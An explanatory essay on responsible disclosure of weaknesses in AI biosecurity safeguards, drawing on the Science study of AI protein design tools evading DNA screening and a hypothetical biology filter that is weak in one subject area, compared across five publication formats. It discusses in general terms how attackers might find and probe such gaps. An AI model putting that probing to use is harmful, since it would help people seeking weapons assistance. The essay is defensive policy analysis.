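In October 2025, *Science* published a study that shows how researchers can disclose a weakness without providing the means to exploit it. In a project led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI protein design tools could help someone evade the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders.

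The researchers found the problem in 2023 and told the makers of the screening software privately. Together they developed and tested improvements, which suppliers could install before the paper appeared. The paper explained the problem and the overall results. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit, which checks who is asking for them and why, and gives fewer people access to the more hazardous material. *Science* agreed to this arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to make their data available to any reader.

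Even after the repair, the software missed about 3% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. Attackers could learn from the publication that a gap remained, but not how to find it. Publication also gave DNA suppliers that had not yet updated their software a reason to do so, which a private warning to the software's makers might not have done.

The method works only if defenders are few enough to warn privately, as screening-software makers and leading AI developers are. It also takes time, and two years would be too long for most AI safeguards because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Controlled access also needs an organisation that can vet applicants for years.

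The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might eventually do some of this work for AI models. Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind is also looking to give the lab trusted access to its models. With that access, the lab's scientists could look for weaknesses themselves instead of relying on companies to report them. However, the lab's announced aims don't include handling companies' confidential test results.

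### One weak filter, published five ways

Suppose a developer tests its biology filter with 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 in each of 20 subject areas. The filter blocks 49 of the 50 requests in each of 19 areas, but only 20 in the remaining area. The overall block rate is 95.1%, but 60% of requests in the weak area get through. The model runs on the developer's own computers, and a repair will take a month.

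| Format | Attackers learn | Regulators learn | Researchers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication now | Which area to try, and that most requests there succeed | Everything, but no sooner than attackers | Enough to check the result and test other models |
| Summary | That about 5% of requests get through | The average, but not the weak area | Too little to find the cause |
| Outside attestation | That a reviewer accepts the developer's account | Whether someone independent is satisfied | The reviewer's conclusion, but not the evidence |
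| Publication after repair | Where the gap used to be | The whole story, a month late | Nearly everything, including whether the repair worked |
| Private report | Nothing, unless it leaks | Everything at once | Nothing |

Full publication does the most harm during the month before the repair. It also brings in the most outside help, but the developer already knows where the problem is and may not need any.

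The summary is safer but could mislead. A regulator who reads that the filter blocks 95% of requests will probably assume the failures are spread evenly, when 30 of the 49 came from one area. If the developer knew this and still described the filter as reliable across biology, it might breach California's rule against misleading statements. To avoid this, the developer could add that performance was uneven and a fix was under way. Attackers would then know that a gap existed, but someone who looked for it by trying one request in each area would expect about 19 out of 20 to be blocked, and those blocks should alert anyone monitoring the account.

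Keeping quiet about an area where safeguards are weak mainly stops people from changing their plans to exploit it. It gives less protection against someone who already wants help in that area, because that person has a 60% chance of getting an answer on the first try, whatever the developer publishes.

An outside reviewer can correct a misleading summary without naming the area of weakness. The reviewer might confirm that the developer has found a serious weakness, limited the danger until the repair and set a reasonable date for it. But if reviewers normally approve without reservations, a statement with reservations will also alert attackers. The developer could avoid this by asking for the statement only after the repair, but that would leave the public uninformed for a month.

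Publishing test results after fixing the gaps they reveal gives researchers nearly all the benefits of full publication. Hindustan Times describes an OpenAI programme that follows part of this sequence by offering vetted applicants a $50,000 bounty to break the company's biology safeguards, so that it can fix what they find. Before publishing, a developer should warn competitors, whose filters may have the same gap. It could also release details of all its repaired gaps together once a quarter, so that a sudden announcement doesn't prompt attackers to test everyone else's filters.

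A private report reaches officials who can demand a repair, but the law might not require a developer to file one. Under the California and New York laws, a weak filter is not by itself a "critical safety incident", because the relevant part of the definition requires actual harm. Officials may also struggle to keep the report secret. One expert RAND consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if officials share it only with those who need to know.

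The formats can be combined. The developer could report privately on the first day, repair the filter within a month, have an outsider test the repair and then publish. A deadline would stop the developer from postponing publication indefinitely. If the repair was late, the developer could announce the delay without naming the area, and regulators would already know the risk from the private report.

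There might never be a safe time to publish a gap in an open-weight model's safeguards, because nobody can fix copies that have already been downloaded. The developer can't fix a high capability score either. DNA suppliers and health agencies could learn how urgent their work is from a summary that gives the level of danger but omits the tasks on which the model did best. They would sometimes need the details in private to know what to prepare for.
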